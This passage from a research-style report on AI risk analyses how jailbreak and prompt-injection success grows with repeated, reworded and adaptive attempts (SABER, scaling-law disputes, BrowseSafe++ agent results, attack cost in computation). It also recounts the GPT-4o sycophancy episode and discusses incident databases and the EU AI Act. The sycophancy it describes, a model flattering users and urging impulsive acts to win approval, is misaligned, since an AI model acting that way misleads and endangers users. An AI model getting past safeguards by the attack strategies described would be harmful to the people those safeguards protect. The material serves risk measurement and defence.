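Ordinary customers would see far fewer failures, because the prompts come from a benchmark of risky requests. If one in 1,000 questions from the pharmacy's customers were of this kind, a 7.6% failure rate would produce about 76 bad answers per million questions. Gemma 3N E4B is also much weaker than current commercial models, and the other models in Broadwater's tests, such as GPT-4o, are older or small.

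Chance doesn't explain all of the 5.5% either. At temperature 0 a model should give the same answer every time, although Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that some models vary even then. In another of Broadwater's tests, four models answered about 225 prompts three times each at temperature 0, and 14.4% of the answers failed. About 65% of the model-prompt pairs would have had no failures if a given model had been equally likely to fail on every prompt, compared with 85.6% if each prompt had failed either every time or never. The actual figure was 81.7%, so most of these failures were probably systematic errors on particular prompts. Raising Gemma's temperature from 0 to 1 added only about two percentage points to its failure rate.

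### Independent tries at a fixed rate

If each try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier tries, then N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 7.6%, this gives 55% after 10 tries and 98% after 50.

The formula suits a provider counting failures across many customers. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that only the average failure rate matters if each question comes at random from the same mix. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million questions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. Its provider should expect an average of one harmful answer a day, and the formula gives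 a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

How often a model gives a harmful answer when asked once is a poor guide to what happens when someone repeats the same question. Angell and colleagues asked five small open models 313 harmful questions, with no attack added. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing its highest-scoring token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per question at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. About a quarter of the questions never got a harmful answer from Llama, which suggests that the rate varied between questions, because 10,000 tries at a uniform 1.6% rate would have succeeded on every one.

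The automated judge's mistakes add up over many tries and may explain some of those successes. They probably don't explain most of Llama's 74.0%, because the same judge found nothing harmful for 82% of Olmo's questions.

The success rate after a given number of tries is also a poor predictor of the rate after more tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each, again with no attack added. Manual inspection found at least one success for about 42% of the requests, while automated methods disagreed sharply with one another. That result would be expected if every request had a 0.54% chance of success on each try, but also if 42% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did. After 1,000 tries, the share of requests with at least one success would be 99.6% in the first case and still 42% in the second.

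### Questions of unequal difficulty

Feng and colleagues, from the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research, developed a method called SABER that allows each question to have its own success rate. It describes the spread of rates with a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a / (a + b). The share of questions on which at least one of N tries succeeds is:

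1 − [Γ(a + b) × Γ(b + N)] / [Γ(b) × Γ(a + b + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When N is large, a simpler formula is close enough:

1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set a to 0.4 and b to 4, so the average success rate on the first try is 0.4 / 4.4, or about 9%. Γ(4.4) is about 10.14 and Γ(4) is 6, so the fraction in the simpler formula is 1.69. Since 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, the share still unbroken after 100 tries is 1.69 × 0.158, or about 27%. The exact formula gives 26.4%, which is a success rate of 73.6%. The table compares this with a uniform rate of 9.1%.

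| Tries per question | Success if every question has the same rate | Success if rates vary around the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 89.4% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 95.8% |

Resistant questions account for the gap. With these values, about 30% of questions have a success rate below 1%, and about 8% have one above 30%. Tries on the weak questions usually succeed early, so later tries are mostly on the resistant ones. Among questions where the first 100 tries all failed, the average chance that the next try succeeds is 0.4 / 104.4, or about 0.4%.

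An average alone can therefore greatly overstate what repeated tries achieve. It can also make the riskier of two models look safer. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of failing on each question at every try, while another always fails on 9% of questions and never on the rest. The first looks much safer on a single try, but after 100 tries per question an attacker has succeeded on 63% of questions with the first model and still only 9% with the second. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two types of attack on GPT-4.1-mini, where one did worse on the first try but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

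A beta distribution also implies that repeated attempts will eventually succeed on every question. Some questions may never be broken, for instance because a filter always blocks them, so Feng and colleagues multiply the result by the share of questions that can be broken. If a fifth could not, the success rate after 100 tries in the example would be 59% instead of 74%, and it could never exceed 80%.

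### SABER's predictions

Testing every question 1,000 times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per question to predict the result of 1,000. The most accurate version of SABER starts from the success rate S(n) measured after n tries:

S(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n / N)^a

They tested it on 159 harmful questions with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treats each question's observed rate as exact. That method assumes that a question with no successes in 100 tries will never have one, so it tends to underestimate success. The paper's introduction gives the average error as 1.25, which appears to be a mistake, since the abstract and results table both give 1.66 and the 12 errors in the table average to that figure.

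Five of the 12 true rates were above 98%, where a prediction has little room to be wrong. On the other seven, SABER was still much more accurate than the simpler method, with an average error of 2.3 points compared with 17.2. Its largest error was 6.05 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

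Any such prediction applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of questions used to make it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers also fix the number of tries before they start, because otherwise they could choose the most favourable point on the curve after seeing the results.

### The power-law dispute

SABER's simpler formula is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the share of unbroken questions by the same factor, 10^(−a). In the worked example the factor is about 0.4, so roughly 27% of questions remain unbroken after 100 tries, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. Two other groups have since found different patterns.

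Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law when they sampled models repeatedly without an attack. Under strong attacks on weaker models, the unbroken share fell much faster:

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × exp(−μN)

C, ν and μ are constants estimated from the data. A positive μ means that even the most resistant question has some minimum chance of being broken on each try. If μ is 0.01, the exponential part alone shrinks the share of unbroken questions by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 tries. A stronger OpenAI model still followed a power law under attack.

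*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) challenged both accounts. In Biroli's data, the exponent (SABER's a) rises from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after several hundred, so a power law fitted to early tries underestimates later success. That would also explain why most of SABER's predictions were too low.

Biroli replaced the beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely resistant questions. Biroli fitted both versions to at most 100 tries, then compared their predictions with results for up to 10,000 tries. On two Qwen models, the new version's estimate of the share of questions still unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta version.

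Biroli attributes the exponential drop to small test sets. With 400 questions, eventually only the most resistant one remains unbroken. The curve then describes a single question with a fixed success rate, so the unbroken share falls exponentially, as in the fixed-rate formula. With more questions, the exponential drop begins later.

This explains Biroli's own data well, but those data come from random changes to prompts. Halder and colleagues also used prompts that an algorithm had optimised to defeat the model, which Biroli's theory doesn't cover. Their exponential could therefore be real in some cases and a product of limited data in others. Biroli's experiments used only open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. A human check found that just 14% of the answers the main judge flagged as jailbreaks were harmful, but Biroli's version still predicted better than the beta version with a stricter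 judge whose flags were right 79% of the time.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another curve, which rises with the attacker's computing power and then levels off. The choice of curve usually matters little to a developer predicting attack success at 1,000 tries from results at 100, since SABER's errors over that range are small. It matters much more for predictions far beyond the tested range.

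### What repetition leaves out

An attacker has three advantages over a customer who encounters a failure by chance: the attacker can repeat a request, choose the weakest point, and reuse whatever worked. The fixed-rate formula and SABER both account for repetition, but they capture the other two advantages poorly or not at all.

Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, without trying to disguise the request, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. Many of these chances were too small to measure by counting harmful answers, so the researchers sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives them more often, then corrected for the alteration. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method can measure a rate of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

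Rewording often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the most harmful of the 25 versions raised the rate from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker can search for such a wording, which a customer would use only by chance.

If 2% of wordings are weak, the fixed-rate formula gives a 64% chance that 50 random wordings include at least one. Angell and colleagues used the same reasoning and a smaller sample to accurately predict the weakest point in a set of unseen questions. The formula can therefore describe a random search, but an attacker who learns from each refusal searches more efficiently.

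*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how much that learning can add to prompt injection, with results for seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks. Testers first tried one fixed injection per task, then made up to 64 attempts, revising the injection in response to the agent's behaviour. The middle column below gives the highest success rate that 64 independent repeats could reach, calculated from each agent's first-try rate with the fixed-rate formula. Differences in difficulty between tasks can only lower that figure, as they did in the SABER example.

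| Agent's model | One fixed injection | Most that 64 independent repeats could achieve | Up to 64 revised attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.4% |

The success rate against GPT-5.5 was more than double what repetition alone would produce at its first-try rate of five successes in 1,024 tasks. Even if the first-try rate were about 1.1%, the top of its 95% range, 64 repeats would succeed only about 50% of the time. Most of the agents had a success rate above the maximum calculated for repetition alone, so revising the attack must have helped. Sonnet 5's rate was well below its maximum, probably because a few tasks were easy to attack and the rest very hard. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded four times as often as attacks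 on GPT-5.5 on the first try, but less than half as often when the attacker persisted. Newer models have since replaced both.

Neither formula accounts for reuse, because both treat every try as independent of earlier ones. Suppose a search succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, and the resulting attack then works half the time. The person who finds the attack needs about 1,000 tries, and each person who copies it needs about two. If 100 other people use it, the average is about 12 tries per person. Random errors can't be reused this way, because a customer who gets a wrong dose by chance learns nothing that makes another wrong dose more likely.

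An attack that succeeds once may fail the next time, but an inconsistent judge can also change the measured success rate. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row before counting a success, the measured rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's decisions, so it came more from the judge's inconsistency than from attacks that stopped working.

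### Robustness as cost to the attacker

A success rate after a fixed number of tries treats all tries as equal, although one type of attack may need hundreds of times as much computation per try as another. Computer security has long measured a system's strength by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. Running a model takes roughly this many:

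operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the computation used by all the models in an attack, including the judge, and report how much the attack needs, on average, to succeed on half of the harmful requests.

Breaking half of the questions is a useful threshold because breaking the last few can take an enormous number of tries. In the worked example for SABER, 18 tries are enough to succeed on half of the questions, but reaching 99% would take about 370,000 if the power law held that far. If every question had the same 9.1% success rate per try, 8 tries would reach half and 49 would reach 99%.

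Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three types of attack on open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with at most ten tries per request. Larger models were harder to break, but mainly with the type of attack that needed the most computation. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the computation needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for that type and only 2.8-fold for the type that needed the least. After ten tries, the type that needed the least computation still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model, compared with 99% for the smaller one. Since attackers can choose the method that works with the least computation, the 2.8-fold increase better indicates how much protection the extra size gives.

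Safety training also had uneven effects. Another round on Qwen3-4B raised the cost of the cheapest attack by 16%. However, the most expensive type of attack reached 50% success within the ten tries on the retrained model, which it had never done on the original. The cost of attacking the retrained model also differed about fivefold between categories of harm, so an average over all requests would overstate the cost of getting the least protected material.

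Attackers can reduce the computation further by reusing attacks developed on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and then tried them on Qwen3-8B, which they treated as a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. This avoided most of the computation needed to attack the larger model directly, but the attacks worked on only 15% of requests, and using more computation on the small model did little to raise that rate.

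A defence can help without stopping every attack. *SecPO* (2026) reports that a training method for resisting prompt injection cut attackers' success rates about tenfold in Qwen3.6-27B and made the remaining successful attacks require more resources. Those attacks could still be hard to notice, because in one set of tests the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks.

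Besides computing power, an attack takes a person's time and, if a provider suspends the attacker's accounts, money for new ones. When an attack on a hosted model needs little computation, the time and the new accounts may matter far more. For example, if a provider suspends an account after 20 flagged attempts, an attack that needs 1,000 such attempts will use up 50 accounts. Someone who downloads the same model can make all 1,000 attempts without an account.

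## How much harm errors and manipulation cause

An attack's success rate doesn't measure how much harm it causes. An attacker may spend weeks getting one forbidden answer and never use it, while a badly weighted training signal can worsen the answers every user of an app receives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) therefore follows a safety standard that defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm to people.

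### Reach, severity, duration and adaptation

The table compares the four kinds of failure by how many people they affect, how bad the worst outcome is, how long they last, and whether they adapt to a fix.

| Failure | People reached | Worst outcome | Duration | Adapts to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | One conversation at a time | Serious for that person, such as a wrong dose | One answer | No |
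| Systematic error | Everyone who meets the faulty layer's conditions | Serious for many people at once | Until someone notices and corrects it | No |
| Evasion | One conversation, or everyone the attacker then targets | Mass casualties, if the answer supplies something a capable attacker lacked | Until the provider blocks the method, though nobody can recall the answer | Yes |
| Tampering | Everyone who uses the altered layer, or only those who meet a cue | At least as bad as a systematic error, with victims and timing the attacker chooses | Until someone finds and removes it | Yes, while the attacker has access |

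How many people a fault affects depends more on whether it is in the model's training, the system prompt or the moderation filter than on whether someone caused it deliberately. For example, a bad instruction in the system prompt of a pharmacy's chatbot affects the same customers whether an employee planted it or a software update accidentally restored it. Random errors are scattered across users, but a large service produces many of them.

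Misuse often harms people outside the conversation. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not interacted directly with the AI system. A product's user count is therefore a poor guide to how many people its misuse can harm.

Severe harm can also occur without an attacker. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a report that Google's Android earthquake alerts underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. That system wasn't a chatbot, but a chatbot that people consult in an emergency could fail just as widely.

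The clearest difference between errors and attacks is that attackers adapt. Fixing 90% of the cases of a recurring error lastingly reduces the harm from that error by roughly 90%, but if a repair blocks 90% of the versions of an attack, attackers can switch to the other 10%, which may undo much of the benefit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. Although nobody had attacked the model, its responses became sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing users. Besides flattering users, the responses could validate their doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse.

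OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, it added that it had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

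An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose training scores each answer by:

total reward = main signal + w × user approval

An honest answer gets 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.9. The total score is the main signal plus w times approval, so the flattering answer scores higher only if w is above 0.6. If w starts at zero and three changes each add 0.25 to it, any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead, by 1.10 to 0.93, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead, by 1.38 to 1.30.

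OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because the company had no launch test for sycophancy. Its general tests of behaviour looked good, and the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that training had begun to reward, so it was a poor way to detect sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the quantitative results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

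The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. After the episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch too, even if it could not measure them precisely.

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and had restored the earlier version of the model by Tuesday. Most users therefore had the faulty model for three to five days, much longer than the 16 hours that Grok's faulty instructions were active that July. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, which is an upper limit on the update's reach because some of them would have used other models or not opened it on those days.

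The update reached about as many people as an attacker could have reached by corrupting the same reward signals. The amount of harm it did is unknown because neither account estimates it. The tendency may also have existed before the update. Atherton's list includes an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt. The incident is dated March 28, four weeks before the release.

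### What incident collections count

The AI Incident Database, whose editors review public submissions drawn mostly from the press, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects news reports automatically and finds many more. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. By early December, it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

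The MIT AI Risk Repository uses language models to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, and tags about half of them as intentionally caused. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. In an older version of the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025, while failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 22% of all incidents.

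Deliberate harm seems to have overtaken error in these figures, but most of it isn't manipulation as this report defines it. In the older version, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation of people. The AI systems involved were most commonly used to make deepfake videos, and a scammer doesn't have to defeat any safeguards if the video generator has no relevant ones.

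Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, distinguishes three kinds of intentional harm: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems themselves. Evasion and tampering can fall under the second or third kind, but harm from a system designed to cause it requires neither.

Few of the 148 additions in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 clearly describe manipulation of a deployed model. In one, somebody reportedly used a prompt to get a Grok-linked trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI tool. By contrast, 27 concern scams, impersonation and fraud, and 19 concern errors such as invented citations in legal and other formal documents.

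The number of entries is also a poor measure of the number of victims. Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images in July 2026, and that mistake counts as one entry, the same as a $13,000 scam against one man in Washington.

### Why the counts mislead

Journalists write about events that are dramatic, recent and easy to describe. Hoffmann therefore expects the database to overrepresent misuse of generative AI, which has driven much of the public debate, compared with less spectacular failures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event to report. Sycophancy can cause this kind of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes a further bias towards large, English-speaking companies.

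Press attention also distorts trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI produces more reports even if harm stays constant, while familiarity can later produce fewer. In a business survey that Stanford HAI cites, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the database's count rose by 55%. However, among organisations that had incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

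Incident counts can depend on what an editor chooses to look for. Atherton searched for older reports from Kosovo after noticing manipulated media around an election there, and warns that the resulting cluster of reports doesn't measure how often such incidents happen.

Attacks on AI systems are easy to miss because someone who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to report it, and a victim may never learn that a chatbot played a part. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that failed attacks also go unreported. They found the data too weak to show whether the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks was rising or falling.

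Errors can be just as hard to see. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025, a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database contained 12 matching entries. The estimate combines ChatGPT's user numbers, OpenAI's statement that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the share of poor answers in OpenAI's tests.

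The true number could be much lower than 4 million, because those tests used deliberately challenging conversations and the team extrapolated the results to all conversations of this kind on every company's chatbot. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would contain only one entry for every 3,300 cases.

In the same estimates, poor responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of poor responses fell from 60% to 33%. Counts of poor responses therefore need to be read alongside the number of conversations, because total harm could grow even as the average conversation became safer.

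Coding rules, which determine how an incident is classified, can push the totals in either direction:

- Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is fair to the accused, but it moves some reckless or concealed conduct into the error column.
- The OECD's monitor counts warnings as hazards. On December 2, 2026 it added an entry for Elon Musk's general remarks about AI and human extinction.
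- OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches for chatbots and self-harm in the monitor's 2025 data. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

Severity is harder to code than intent. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A ranking of errors and attacks by total harm would depend heavily on severity ratings.

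The collections show that both kinds of harm are common and that people who mean harm cause a large share of reported incidents, but they can't establish what share of all harm comes from manipulated safety layers.

### Which deserves more effort

Some researchers think ordinary malfunction deserves priority. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that deployed AI systems often don't work, and that policymakers pay too little attention to this. They think protecting people from a system must start with checking whether it works. Hoffmann supports part of this position. She finds that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities, and warns that policies focused on the most capable models neglect careless use of simpler ones. But she also treats misuse and attacks as serious problems that need their own remedies.

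Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for prioritising misuse before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He warned that within two to three years AI might supply the steps that most people lack to carry out large biological attacks. OpenAI's launch process reflected a similar priority in early 2025, when most of the tests that could block a release concerned malicious users.

The two sides can agree about every incident so far and still disagree about priorities, because they may differ on how likely a catastrophic attack is. Suppose ordinary errors cause 1,000 deaths a year, and a successful biological attack would kill a million people. If the chance of such an attack is 0.1% a year, the expected deaths from errors and attacks are equal. At 0.01%, attacks would cause a tenth as many expected deaths as errors, and at 1%, ten times as many.

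Experience can't yet settle which figure is closer. If no such attack happens in four years, the highest annual probability consistent with that record at the 95% level is:

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

Four years without a disaster are therefore compatible with all three probabilities in the example. The record doesn't establish that the probability is low, and anyone who argues from it is assuming so. An argument based on the size of the worst case still has to show that it is likely enough to matter.

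The comparison also has to subtract what attackers could do without AI:

added harm = (probability with AI − probability without AI) × people killed

If the annual probability is 0.1% with AI but would be 0.08% without it, AI adds 200 expected deaths a year, not 1,000. Amodei addressed this by claiming that some of the missing knowledge wasn't available from search engines or textbooks. The Government Accountability Office's tests don't show how much AI adds to the risk, because they had no comparison group working without a chatbot.

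According to the OECD's monitor, attackers used AI-assisted tools in a recent breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations. The monitor's summary doesn't establish whether the attackers needed those tools to succeed, or whether they had to get past any model's safeguards.

For errors too, estimates should subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Somebody who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot might otherwise have asked a pharmacist, found worse advice online or asked nobody. Mengesha and colleagues therefore call for estimates of net harm, which also count any harm that AI prevents.

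Even a correct estimate of total harm wouldn't fully determine which problem to work on next, because some problems take less effort to reduce than others. Testing for sycophancy would have taken OpenAI little effort compared with withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. Ziosi and colleagues describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, and say that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

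The right balance probably differs between organisations. The pharmacy chain's chatbot gives attackers little they couldn't get from any other chatbot, but it could give thousands of customers the wrong dose, so the chain should put most of its effort into errors. A provider whose model could help someone build a biological weapon has a much stronger reason to concentrate on misuse, since slightly reducing an attacker's chance of success could outweigh many everyday improvements. It still needs to test for ordinary errors, because its customers can't correct the model's training. Gradual releases and quick rollbacks help with both errors and misuse.

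### Errors and attacks in EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act treats errors and manipulation separately. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

The law requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within them or their surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs.

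The next paragraph requires systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information.

This division is sensible because the remedies differ. A backup helps if the main system fails by chance, but an attack may exploit a weakness that both share. However, the wording doesn't clearly cover an employee who secretly rewrites a system prompt, because the employee isn't obviously a third party and the change isn't an ordinary fault. The May 2025 edit to Grok's system prompt would have been hard to place under either paragraph, even if the law had applied.

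These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. General-purpose chatbots aren't automatically high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't necessarily cover a repeat of the GPT-4o episode.

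The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which could eventually produce better figures than the press does. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act's definition of "serious" leaves out many harms, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports.
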